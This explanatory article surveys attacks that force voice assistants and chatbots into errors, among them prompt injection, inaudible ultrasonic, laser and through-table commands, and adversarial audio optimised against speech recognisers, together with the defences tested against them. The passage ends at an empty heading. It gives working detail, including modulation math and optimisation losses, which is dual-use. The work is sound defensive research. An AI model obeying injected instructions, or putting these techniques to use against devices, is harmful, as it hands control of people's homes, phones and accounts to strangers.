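# Attacks that make voice assistants and chatbots err, and the defences tested against them

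## How voice assistants and chatbots turn input into action, and where errors can be forced

A voice assistant is a program that takes spoken requests and answers them or acts on them. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant are the best known. A chatbot does much the same with typed text, and the language models behind chatbots now also run the newer voice assistants. People use voice assistants to set timers and play music, and also to send messages, buy things and control devices in their homes.

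Voice assistants and chatbots make mistakes on their own, but an attacker can also force mistakes by shaping what the system hears or reads, for instance with ultrasonic commands or with text inside a calendar invitation. Both kinds of mistake are prediction errors, meaning outputs (transcripts, intents, replies or actions) that differ from the right ones for what the user said or wanted. The trained parts of these systems all make predictions by estimating the most likely words for a stretch of sound, or the most likely next piece of text, and an attacker can skew these estimates.

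### From sound to action: the classic chain

When someone says "turn off the lights" to a smart speaker, the microphone turns the sound wave into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that this rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the speech. A filter removes higher frequencies that would otherwise appear in the recording as false lower ones. Software then cuts the measurements into short, overlapping frames and computes features that describe how the energy in each frame spreads across frequencies. The later stages work from these features.

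The device must also decide whether anyone is talking to it. In Apple's description of the system for "Hey Siri" and "Siri", a small neural network runs all the time on a low-power processor. For each frame of audio, it gives probabilities for 23 states: three for each of the seven speech sounds in the trigger phrases, one for silence and one for background. A second algorithm combines these over successive frames into a score, and a high score wakes a larger model that examines the same audio again. On a personal device, another model compares the voice with a profile made from five phrases that the owner spoke during set-up. A last set of checks covers the whole utterance and estimates whether the speaker was addressing the device. One of these checks uses the alternative transcripts that the speech recogniser considered, because background noise tends to produce more of them than a real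 request does. An attacker has to get past all these checks or wait until the user has woken the assistant.

A model called the speech recogniser then turns the sound into text. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, in which an acoustic model maps the features to speech sounds and a language model determines the words. An intent classifier then reduces the sentence to a few fields, here something like "switch off" and "lights".

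According to Amazon's documentation, when a user asks Alexa to switch off a lamp, Alexa sends a short message, the "TurnOff" directive, to the service that controls the lamp. The directive defines no payload, so the service receives the decision without the evidence for it and has no basis for distinguishing a clear request from a doubtful one. The device's maker can, but does not have to, require Alexa to check with the user first.

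### The same request through a language model with tools

An audio-language model takes sound directly as input, without a separate transcript. An encoder converts the recording into vectors, which are lists of numbers in the same form the model uses for pieces of text. These vectors join the rest of the input, which already contains the developer's written instructions and a list of tools with the fields each one needs. The model then produces its output one piece at a time, predicting each from everything that came before.

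For "turn off the lights", the model outputs a structured request: use the switch tool, device "lights", state "off". Ordinary software outside the model reads the request, switches off the lights and writes the result back into the model's input. The model then produces a spoken confirmation. This design may still include a wake-word detector, but it has no separate speech recogniser or intent classifier, and no transcript that a developer could log or filter before the assistant acts. Some assistants combine the two designs by putting a language model after an ordinary speech recogniser.

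A single error can have wider effects when an assistant can use tools. When Amazon launched Alexa+, its assistant built on language models, in February 2025, it stressed that the models could chain several calls, so one request can book a restaurant table and then text a friend about it. Alexa+ can also navigate websites that offer no programming interface. Apple's new Siri AI has a similar reach. According to Expansión's *No es Gemini* (2026), it can use actions inside apps, and it draws on whatever is on the screen and on an index of the user's messages, mail, notes and photos. Much of that material comes from other people.

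### Why a chatbot can take data for an instruction

A chatbot's input, called its context, is one long stream of text. It usually starts with the operator's instructions, known as the system prompt. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow, often with documents that the software fetched to help with the latest question. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a financial assistant in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The operator tells the assistant to be concise, the user asks about a company's cash flow, and the software adds the company's financial results to the same context before the model answers.

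The parts of the input may be labelled, but nothing in the model enforces the labels. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database could run text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent that because a database engine can treat a given field as data whatever it contains. A language model has no such field, and it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so a sentence in a fetched document can shift the prediction just as a sentence from the operator can.

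Prompt injection is input that a language model treats as an instruction although its author had no authority to give one. In direct prompt injection, the author is the user, who tries to override the operator. In indirect prompt injection, the author is a third party, whose text or speech reaches the model through material that the assistant reads or hears for the user. In an example from David C, the victim is a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it.

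David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw. Developers can train a model to give more weight to the operator's text, or mark the data as data. Both make an attack harder, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate instructions from data.

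### Three ways to be wrong

A system can mishear the words. Apple lists "seriously" and "cereal" among the things that can wake Siri by accident.

A voice assistant can also recognise every word correctly and still misjudge the meaning. T3's *Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* reports that, until a recent update, Google's Gemini for Home could lose track of what "turn them back on" referred to after the command "turn off the living room lights".

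A voice assistant can also act on a command from someone without the authority to give it. If a passer-by shouts "turn off the lights" through an open window and the lights go out, the transcript and the intent are both correct, but the assistant should not have accepted the request from that person.

The difference matters because a defence against one kind of error does little against the others. A perfect speech recogniser would not have helped against the passer-by, whose words it would have transcribed correctly. Attacks can also combine these errors. With ultrasonic commands, the recogniser produces words that nobody in the room heard, and the assistant then carries out a stranger's order. Errors can also carry over from one stage to the next, as with the lamp that receives only "off". *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other machines that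 act in the physical world, describes how errors in perception carry over into planning and action, often growing on the way.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Some attackers are users who want the system to break its operator's rules. Others are third parties who never touch the device and only supply audio or text for it to process. Studies of voice attacks and indirect prompt injection mostly assume a third party.

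Knowledge matters as much as position. In a white-box attack the attacker has access to the model's internal parameters; in a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and look at what comes out. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows, say, the model's design but not its parameters. The parameters are valuable because they make it possible to calculate how each small change to a recording moves the output. That is the usual route to adversarial audio, a recording altered slightly, by optimisation, so that a model gives an output the attacker chose. If x is the host recording (the ordinary speech or music in which the attack hides), f the model and t the attacker's chosen output, the task is to find an alteration δ such that

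f(x + δ) = t, with the size of δ below a limit ε.

Without the parameters, an attacker can estimate the same information from many queries, or build the recording against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. According to Wang and colleagues, a good estimate takes 1,000 queries or more, and commercial services tend to limit how many one user may send. The same researchers tried six attack techniques on commercial systems, including Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby, and found that attacks made with white-box access worked poorly on them. They tested the assistants as they were in 2023, and the result is weak evidence about audio-language models.

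An attack's success also depends on how the audio reaches the system. A researcher can feed a recording to the model as a file, which preserves every detail of the alteration. An over-the-air attack plays the recording through a loudspeaker, and a microphone picks it up. The sound loses energy on the way, and walls and furniture add echoes, so an alteration that works as a file can fail in a room. A success rate measured with files therefore doesn't predict success over the air, though it may be a fair estimate for a chatbot that accepts audio uploads.

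Most attacks come after training, when the model is in use. An attacker who can tamper with the training data or the model itself can instead plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST points out that a backdoor attack also requires control over the input, because someone must later add the trigger to it. Wang and colleagues thought such attacks would be hard to carry out on commercial voice assistants because outsiders rarely have access to the training data.

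### How researchers keep score

The usual measure for a speech recogniser is the word error rate. It compares the transcript with what the speaker said and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), as a share of the N words spoken:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If a speaker says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the transcript reads "turn off the chicken lights please", there is one substitution and one insertion against five spoken words, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%. The transcript "turn off kitchen lights" has a rate of 1/5, or 20%, and the right lights still go out. "Turn on the kitchen lights" also has a rate of 20%, but it does the opposite of what the speaker wanted. The rate is a poor guide to harm because it counts all words equally. It can also exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors.

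Attack success rate looks at the outcome instead:

attack success rate = trials in which the system does what the attacker intended / all trials

An attack's success rate depends heavily on what counts as success, because an attack may reliably spoil a transcript but rarely produce the sentence the attacker wanted.

Defences that try to detect attacks need other measures. Call an attack that the detector flags a true positive (TP) and one that it misses a false negative (FN). A harmless input that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it lets through a true negative (TN). Then:

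true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

A detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are, and laboratory tests often make them far more common than they would be in a home. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless recordings, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 900 attacks and 10 harmless recordings, a precision of about 99%. If only 10 of 10,000 recordings were attacks, the same detector would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 100, and its precision would fall to about 8%.

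For adversarial audio there is also the question of how strong the alteration is. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the host recording with the power of what the attacker added, in decibels (dB):

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(power of host recording / power of alteration)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the host recording has 100 times the power of the alteration, and at 30 dB it has 1,000 times. An attack with a higher ratio is usually harder to notice. However, some methods place the alteration near strong frequencies in the host recording, where people tend not to hear it, so two recordings with the same ratio can sound quite different. In tests with background noise, the ratio compares the spoken command with the noise of the room.

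### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

Most defences look good against the attacks their designers had in mind. An adaptive attack is one designed to defeat a defence the attacker knows about. Suppose a filter blocks every message that contains a suspicious phrase. It scores 100% against a collection of old attacks that all use the phrase. An attacker who knows about the filter rephrases the message, and David C points out that there are endless ways to do so.

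A fixed test measures what share of a given list of attacks a defence stops. An attacker needs only one input that passes the defence and still has the intended effect, and is free to search for it. A defence can therefore score very well on a long list while such inputs remain easy to find. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to beat 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

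A defence that stops lazy attackers is worth having, since real attackers may often be lazy or short of money. But its score against them doesn't show that it would protect against anyone with a reason to try harder. Even an adaptive test gives only a lower limit on the danger, since NIST warns that evaluations can miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could find.

For this reason, NIST and David C advise developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose material it is processing. While reading a stranger's email, an assistant could then use only the tools that the stranger could use directly.

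## DolphinAttack and its successors: commands people cannot hear

In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) at Zhejiang University made phones and smart speakers obey commands that nobody in the room could hear. They shifted spoken commands up into ultrasound, above the limit of human hearing at about 20 kHz, and played them close to the devices. The microphones produced a usable copy of the speech from the ultrasound, and the speech recognisers transcribed it correctly, as if someone had said the commands aloud.

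### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

The attack works even though the filter in front of the converter removes everything above the audible range, because the signal first passes through two parts that are not perfectly linear. These are a thin membrane that bends with the air pressure and an amplifier that strengthens the resulting voltage.

A linear component puts out the same frequencies that went in, only stronger or weaker. A real one also adds a little of the signal's square. If s(t) is the incoming sound, the output is roughly

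output(t) = A × s(t) + B × s(t)²

where A is the normal gain and B is much smaller. Squaring a signal creates frequencies that it did not contain, and the attacker chooses s so that the new frequencies include the voice.

The method is amplitude modulation, as in AM radio. The attacker takes a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength follow the waveform of the voice, m(t):

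s(t) = (1 + m(t)) × cos(2π × carrier frequency × t)

Suppose the "voice" is a single 400 Hz tone and the carrier is at 25 kHz. Multiplying out gives three tones:

s(t) = cos(2π × 25,000t) + ½ cos(2π × 24,600t) + ½ cos(2π × 25,400t)

All three lie above 20 kHz, so a person in the room hears nothing. Inside the microphone, the rule cos²x = ½ + ½ cos 2x gives the square:

s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² × cos(2π × 50,000t)

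The second part lies around 50 kHz, and the filter removes it together with the original ultrasound. The first part survives. With m(t) = cos(2π × 400t), it leaves

B × [¾ + cos(2π × 400t) + ¼ cos(2π × 800t)]

The middle term is the 400 Hz tone, back in the audible range. The constant makes no sound, and the 800 Hz tone is distortion, a quarter as strong as the 400 Hz tone. Subtraction gives the same frequencies more quickly, because squaring produces the difference between every pair of tones: 25,000 − 24,600 = 400, and 25,400 − 24,600 = 800.

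Speech is a mixture of many tones, and all of them are shifted down in frequency this way, with some distortion from the m(t)² inside the bracket. Zhang and colleagues measured the distortion on the word "Hey". The version recovered from ultrasound scored 7.6, against 3.1 for a recording played normally, and recognisers typically accept anything below 8. On some devices the distortion can be too strong. With certain carriers, a Nexus 7 tablet produced overtones of a 400 Hz test tone that were stronger than the tone itself, and its recogniser then rejected the commands. An attacker therefore has to study the target model first, although two identical iPhones gave similar results.

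### What DolphinAttack could do

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 device models and seven recognisers, including Siri, Alexa, Google Now, Microsoft's Cortana and Samsung's S Voice. They checked whether ultrasound could wake each assistant and, separately, whether it could give a command to an assistant they had woken by hand. They counted an attempt as a success only if every word of the transcript was correct.

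The attack worked on nearly all the devices. Phones dialled a number, an iPad started a FaceTime video call, computers opened a website or switched to airplane mode, and an Amazon Echo accepted "Open the back door". The researchers also entered a command into an Audi's navigation system. The exception was the iPhone 6 Plus, which woke up only from 2 cm away and recognised no commands.

Siri was supposed to wake only for its owner's voice. The DolphinAttack researchers trained it on one synthetic voice and then tried "Hey Siri" in 89 others, 35 of which woke it. Siri checked the speaker only at the wake phrase, so the command that followed could be in any voice.

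Distance was the main limit, and an attacker in 2017 had to come very close to the victim or leave equipment nearby. The attack's maximum range varied by device from 2 to 175 cm, and was 165 cm for the Echo and 10 cm for the Audi. Noise also made the attack less reliable. An Apple Watch accepted "turn on airplane mode" every time at office noise levels, but only 80% of the time at café levels and 30% at street levels. The shorter wake phrase still worked 90% of the time in street noise. For a walk-by attack, the researchers built a portable transmitter from a phone and less than $3 worth of parts, which had a range of 27 cm.

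### Longer range and ordinary loudspeakers

Turning up the power does not solve the range problem, because loudspeakers are nonlinear too. At high power, the speaker itself squares the signal, which makes the secret command audible.

Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, kept the speakers from audibly reproducing the command by splitting the signal over 61 small ultrasonic speakers. Some played only the carrier, and the rest played narrow slices of the voice's spectrum. No speaker had both the carrier and the voice, so none could reproduce the command. Squaring a narrow slice leaves only a very low rumble, and the researchers chose the slices so that the total rumble stayed below the threshold of hearing. The carrier and slices combined to form the command only in the victim's microphone. The array reached about 7.6 metres, where roughly half the attempts to wake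 a device succeeded. The attack worked from outside a house through open windows, but closing the windows and doors stopped it.

The need for specialised ultrasonic speakers is another obstacle for attackers. NUIT, which Qi Xia, Qian Chen and Shouhuai Xu published in 2023, uses near-ultrasound, at the top of the audible range, where ordinary loudspeakers still work and most adults hear little, so the victim's own equipment can deliver the attack. Zhang and colleagues had already suggested hiding commands in an online video, but they avoided frequencies between 18 and 20 kHz because children can hear them, and they expected carriers below 20 kHz to spoil the recovered speech. *METAGUARDIAN* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) reports that NUIT nevertheless succeeded more than 80% of the time at 3.8 metres.

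### Through the table and through the window

Sound also travels through solids. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) stuck a $5 vibrating disc to the underside of a table and sent ultrasound through the tabletop into a phone lying on it. The attack worked on 15 of the 17 phone models tested. It failed on the Huawei Mate 9 and the Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, probably because their bodies damp the vibration. On an aluminium strip, the attack still worked every time at 9.1 metres, the length of the longest strip the researchers could buy.

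SurfingAttack also let the attacker hold a conversation with the assistant. A first command turned the phone's volume down so low that people nearby would hardly notice the assistant's replies, which a microphone hidden under the table picked up. In demonstrations, the researchers had the assistant read out a text message containing a passcode. They also had it call a friend of the owner, and spoke to the friend in a synthetic copy of the owner's voice. Five volunteers, who were not looking at their screens, noticed nothing when the researchers attacked their phones.

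The table's material made a large difference. On fibreboard the range fell to about 50 cm, and a plastic table or a tablecloth with a non-woven backing blocked the attack. The attack also failed against the Amazon Echo and Google Home, probably because too little of the vibration passed from the table through the speaker to its microphones.

Sending a command through a solid is difficult partly because different frequencies travel at different speeds, which spreads the command out in time. *SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compensates for this. It uses six microphones to pick up the knock when the victim puts the phone down and calculates the phone's distance from the sound. A speech generator then produces the command in a copy of the victim's voice, distorted in advance so that passing through the table cancels the distortion. The median rate of waking the assistant was above 89.8%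 on six phones, including the Samsung Galaxy S24, while SurfingAttack stayed at or below 74% on the same phones. The comparison may favour SUAD, because SurfingAttack reached at most 110 cm on any material in these tests, far less than Yan and colleagues had managed on metal with their own equipment. SUAD's speech generator had also been trained on recordings of the same table materials as those in the tests.

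Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, found that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as if it were sound. They varied a laser beam's brightness to match the waveform of a spoken command and aimed it at the microphone's opening. The attack does not need the carrier or the squared term, because the brightness follows the voice directly. A laser of five milliwatts, the power of a laser pointer, controlled many smart-home devices, and one of about 60 milliwatts controlled phones and tablets.

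The laser beam worked at 110 metres, the longest distance the researchers could test safely, as well as from another building and through closed windows. A closed window had stopped the speaker array. The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone and must aim precisely, but the lights on a smart speaker show when it has accepted a command. Sugawara and colleagues used such commands to unlock front doors, open garage doors, shop at the owner's expense, and unlock and start cars linked to a Google account. Some devices asked for a PIN but let the attacker keep guessing.

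### Stopping ultrasound at the microphone

The most direct defence is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this and pointed to the iPhone 6 Plus as a sign that it can be done, but they did not build or test a new microphone. A redesign would not help the devices people already own, and Ning and colleagues note that most microphones are chips that only the manufacturer can modify.

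Zhang and colleagues also proposed adding a circuit before the existing filter to detect ultrasound carrying a voice signal, recover that signal and subtract it from the recording. Ordinary speech should be unaffected, because it has no matching copy in the ultrasound. This too was only a proposal, with no accuracy figures or adaptive test.

MetaGuardian, designed by Ning and colleagues, is a 3D-printed resin cover for the microphone, which itself needs no changes. It clips onto a phone or sits on top of a smart speaker. Three small cavities inside it resonate with ultrasound and absorb it. One cavity alone covers only a narrow band, and the usual design would need about 13. Ning and colleagues placed three in a row, 0.1 mm apart, so that they influence one another and together cover 16 to 40 kHz. In simulations, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. A coiled channel distorts frequencies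 that matter for adversarial audio, and the opaque resin blocks lasers.

The researchers tested the cover on nine devices, including the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro and the fifth-generation Echo Dot, with 30 attempts per attack. It stopped every attempt by DolphinAttack, NUIT and the speaker array of Roy and colleagues at the distances where these attacks usually work. At half a metre, it still stopped more than 93% of attempts. For laser attacks, the researchers detected no light passing through the resin, but they did not test laser commands on a covered device.

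In tests, the covered devices recognised every ordinary command from synthetic voices and from 20 volunteers. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that the cover is bulky and unattractive and may interfere with features that use ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. They did not test an adaptive attack, and they say a fixed filter would fail against one that hops between frequencies.

All three ultrasonic attacks in their tests also came through the air. When Yan and colleagues blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape, DolphinAttack stopped working but SurfingAttack did not, because the vibration reached the microphone through the body of the phone. A cover over the opening may therefore do little against an attack through the table. For that case, Yan and colleagues suggest putting the phone on a soft woven cloth, which is much cheaper.

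### Looking for traces of the squared term

Software can instead check the recording for commands that the microphone has recovered from ultrasound. This requires no new hardware, but the detector has to find some difference between those commands and spoken ones.

Zhang and colleagues saw that attack recordings differed from normal ones between 500 and 1,000 Hz, and trained a simple classifier on 15 features of the sound. They had only 24 recordings, all of "Hey Siri" in synthetic voices. They trained the classifier on ten and tested it on the other 14, and it correctly identified all seven attacks and all seven normal recordings. This is very little evidence, because a detector that misses a quarter of all attacks would still catch all seven about 13% of the time. The researchers did not measure the effect on everyday use or try an adaptive attack.

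The difference also does not hold for every attack, since Yan and colleagues found no significant gap in that range when the command came through a table. They proposed comparing the energy between 10 and 20 kHz, where a human voice has almost none, with the energy below 10 kHz. This measure separated 54 varied attacks from the original recordings, but it cannot work on phones that discard everything above 10 kHz, such as the Xiaomi Mi 5. Yan and colleagues did not report a false positive rate for everyday speech or test an adaptive attack.

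Roy and colleagues looked for a trace that the attacker cannot avoid leaving. In the worked example, squaring produced both the 400 Hz tone and the distortion from m(t)². With real speech, part of this distortion falls below 50 Hz, where natural speech has almost no energy, and that part rises and falls with the voice. Because a square is never negative, the distortion also pushes the peaks of the waveform to one side. Their detector measures the energy below 50 Hz, how closely that energy follows the voice, and how lopsided the waveform is.

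An attacker could add low-frequency noise to hide the trace, but this raises the energy at those frequencies, which is also a warning sign. Roy and colleagues tested 4,000 attempts to disguise the trace, most with random noise and 500 with more careful distortions, and also added four kinds of noise designed to mask it. In 12 hours of recordings, the detector caught about 98% of attacks, and about 97% of its warnings were correct. It raised somewhat more false alarms in very loud surroundings. This was a real adaptive test, but the same team designed both the defence and the attacks, and they offer no proof that a cleverer disguise would fail.

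A weakness found later came from differences between devices, not from disguised attacks. Ning and colleagues recorded one attack command 30 times on different devices and computed features of the same kind. The features varied between devices by 17%, 22% and 81%, and the detector mistook the attack for a normal command on the iPhone 14 Pro, Xiaomi 14 and Pixel 8 Pro. The researchers used a single command and were promoting a rival defence, so the result does not show how often the detector fails. But it suggests that a threshold set in 2018 cannot be applied unchanged to a new phone.

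Ultrasound fades faster in air than speech does, so another approach is to compare how loud a command is at each of a device's microphones. Li and colleagues report that EarArray, a 2021 detector that does this, identified inaudible commands with 99% accuracy. Roy and colleagues had earlier built a detector on the same principle, then defeated it by aiming two ultrasound beams at the device from opposite sides. The method also needs more microphones than many phones and watches have.

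Detectors can also make the assistant unavailable. Several systems switch off the assistant or the microphone when they detect an attack, so a false alarm locks out the user, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the assistant can trigger the alarm on purpose.

### Jamming the command inside the microphone

Liu and colleagues designed a defence meant to leave the assistant running. The phone's speaker constantly plays a quiet 18 kHz signal, which hardly affects the recording on its own. When an attack arrives, the microphone's squared term mixes the attacker's carrier with the signal and brings both the command and the interference down into the audible range, where the interference garbles the command.

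An attack's start time and carrier are not known in advance, so Liu and colleagues optimised the defence signal against commands with random delays and carriers until a recogniser got more than 70% of the characters wrong. The signal blocked over 98% of attempts by SUAD, SurfingAttack and DolphinAttack from half a metre, and the result held when they varied the delay and the carrier. They also played normal wake commands 100 times with the defence running and found no effect on the assistant.

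Liu and colleagues tested random timing but not an adaptive attack. The jamming signal repeats in a loop, so an attacker could record it and optimise a command to survive it. The speaker also has to play all the time, at a frequency that Zhang and colleagues had ruled out for their own attack because children can hear it. Against a laser attack, the jamming signal would have no ultrasonic carrier to mix with.

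### Current devices and real attacks

These attacks remained possible on phones made after 2017. Ning and colleagues list DolphinAttack, NUIT, the speaker array and Light Commands as compatible with all nine of their devices, which run six different assistants. But they took their success rates for unprotected devices from the original papers, so those rates do not show whether newer phones are easier or harder to attack. Liu and colleagues provide more recent measurements, mostly for attacks through a table. They also ran DolphinAttack through the air from 50 cm, and it succeeded less often the larger the object in the way.

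None of these experiments used Alexa+ or the other new assistants built on language models. With the same microphone, an audio-language model would receive the same recovered speech as a classic recogniser, but it might not act on the commands. The AudioAgentSecurity benchmark includes ultrasonic samples to test whether it would.

The assistant's settings determine what a successful command can do. In March 2019, for example, Google replaced voice unlocking with an option that controls whether the assistant reveals personal information on a locked phone. If the owner has switched that option off, SurfingAttack cannot get the assistant to read out a passcode. Android and iOS also let users disable the assistant on the lock screen, which stops the attack while the phone is locked. These settings work against every route in this section, including the laser, because they limit what the assistant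 can do regardless of how the command reaches it.

The published attacks are all demonstrations by researchers, and none of the studies describes a criminal case. Ning and colleagues consider attacks at close range unlikely because speaker arrays and amplifiers are hard to hide. That argument is weaker for attacks that use a small disc under a café table or a video played through the victim's own loudspeaker. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a victim who hears nothing may blame an odd call or message on the assistant's mistakes.

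## Hidden commands in music and speech: adversarial audio against speech recognisers

DolphinAttack hides a command by moving it above the range of human hearing. An attacker can also hide a command in sound that people can hear, because speech recognisers and human listeners rely on different features of the sound. These attacks do not require a flaw in the microphone. The earliest ones sounded like bursts of noise, and later ones sounded like ordinary speech or songs.

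### Noise that phones obeyed

The features that a speech recogniser computes from each frame of sound leave out much of what helps a person follow speech. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) reduced spoken commands to such features and then built new sounds from the features alone. They did not know exactly which features Google's recogniser used, so they adjusted four settings by hand until they could no longer understand the command but the recogniser still accepted it.

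The researchers played three commands to a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6 from about three metres away, with background noise, and paid online workers to transcribe the recordings. The attack worked best with "OK Google". The phones recognised the garbled version in 95% of trials and the workers in 22%, while both recognised the normal version about 90% of the time. The phones recognised the garbled "Turn on airplane mode" in 45% of trials and the workers in 24%. The attack failed with "Call 911". The researchers had thought the garbled version unintelligible, but the workers recognised it 94% of the time and the phones only 40%. The phones detected no speech beyond 3.5 metres.

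Carlini and colleagues also made a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. Because they knew its parameters, they could build a command from scratch, giving each speech sound about four frames instead of the dozen or so a person would take. This had little effect on Sphinx's recognition, but people heard something like white noise. Played from half a metre away, one such command worked 82 times out of 100, and the workers understood only one of 377 attempts. The command took 32 hours to make because the researchers had to play and re-record it throughout the optimisation. It was also tuned to one loudspeaker.

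*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) presented attacks that needed neither white-box knowledge nor particular loudspeakers and microphones. Four years later, Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of garbled command on commercial systems. Transcription services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft still recognised nine or ten out of ten of the 2016 commands when given them as audio files. When commands were played over the air, no assistant accepted more than two out of ten, and Siri and Bixby accepted none.

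### Calculating the alteration

A burst of noise may make people suspicious even if they can't understand it. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) instead altered an ordinary recording so slightly that it sounded almost the same, but the recogniser transcribed it as whatever text they chose. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network whose parameters anyone could download.

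The method resembles the training of a neural network. In training, the recordings stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model gives the right transcripts. In the attack, the parameters stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the recording until the model gives the wrong one. Both need a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the desired transcript. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, here 16,000 for each second. For every one of them, the attacker works backwards through the model to calculate the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. All the numbers then move a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

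new δ = old δ − step size × gradient of the loss

The attack repeats this up to 5,000 times. A single large step was not enough to produce a chosen sentence, because changes in the model's output are far from proportional to changes in the sound.

The loss itself takes some care, since nobody tells the model when each letter should occur. For each of 50 frames a second, DeepSpeech gives a probability to every letter, to the space and to a "blank". To turn a sequence of these symbols into text, the software merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks, so "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Many sequences lead to the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs:

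P(phrase) = sum of P(sequence) over all sequences that reduce to the phrase

loss = −log P(target phrase)

Suppose the audio has two frames, and in each the model gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank (–) 0.6. The sequences "a a", "a –" and "– a" all reduce to "a", so the transcript "a" has a probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64 and the loss is about 0.45. If the attacker wants "a", the optimisation changes the sound to raise that probability towards 1, which lowers the loss towards 0.

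The attacker also wants the alteration to be quiet. Carlini and Wagner therefore solved

minimise |δ|² + c × loss(x + δ, t), with the level of δ at most τ

where |δ|² is the energy of the alteration and c sets how much the transcript matters compared with quietness. They started with a generous limit τ. Whenever they found an alteration that worked, they lowered the limit and continued, until they could find no solution. They measured the level by comparing peaks:

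level of δ = 20 × log₁₀(largest value in δ / largest value in x)

At −20 dB, the alteration's peak is a tenth as high as the recording's. This differs from the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares average power.

### What worked on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech from volunteers, and chose ten wrong transcripts for each. Their attack made the recogniser produce the chosen transcript, letter for letter, every time. The alterations averaged −31 dB relative to the recordings, which means an alteration's peak was about 1/35 of the recording's. Altering one recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per recording when the researchers processed ten at once.

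They then found a more economical loss. If the target is "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX", only the X has to change, but the original loss also rewards making the A more like an A. The new loss for each frame is

max(score of the strongest rival − score of the wanted symbol, 0)

which is zero as soon as the wanted symbol leads. It brought the mean level down to −38 dB, or about 1/80 of the recording's peak. The drawback is that these recordings reliably fool only a greedy decoder, which picks the single most likely sequence. In the two-frame example, such a decoder would choose "– –", with a probability of 0.36, and print nothing, although "a" is more likely overall. A decoder that compares many sequences often produced something close to the target but not the exact phrase.

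With an alteration at −20 dB, the same method made the recogniser transcribe classical music without vocals as chosen sentences. Hiding speech from the recogniser was easiest, since an alteration below −45 dB could make it return an empty transcript for any phrase.

None of these recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Even when the file was fed directly to the recogniser, a little random noise that left normal transcripts unchanged could make the attack fail. Carlini and Wagner made some recordings withstand such noise by making the alteration about 10 dB louder, and others withstand MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder. The 100% success rate therefore shows that an attacker with DeepSpeech's parameters could control its output completely, but only if the attacker could give it the file directly.

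### Hiding the alteration from the ear

A limit on loudness applies equally to all frequencies, but human hearing varies with frequency. A strong tone makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, even for a moment after it stops. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard sounds that people would not notice.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used masking to hide commands. They calculated how loud an added sound could be at each frequency and moment before a listener would hear it, and steered the optimisation towards where louder additions would go unheard. On Kaldi, a widely used open-source recogniser, the attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases, and a ten-second recording took less than two minutes to make. Listeners did not hear the hidden sentences and understood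 the original speech as well as before.

However, masking can hide only limited alterations to the audio. Wang and colleagues point out that black-box and over-the-air attacks usually need alterations too strong for masking to hide.

### Songs played through a loudspeaker

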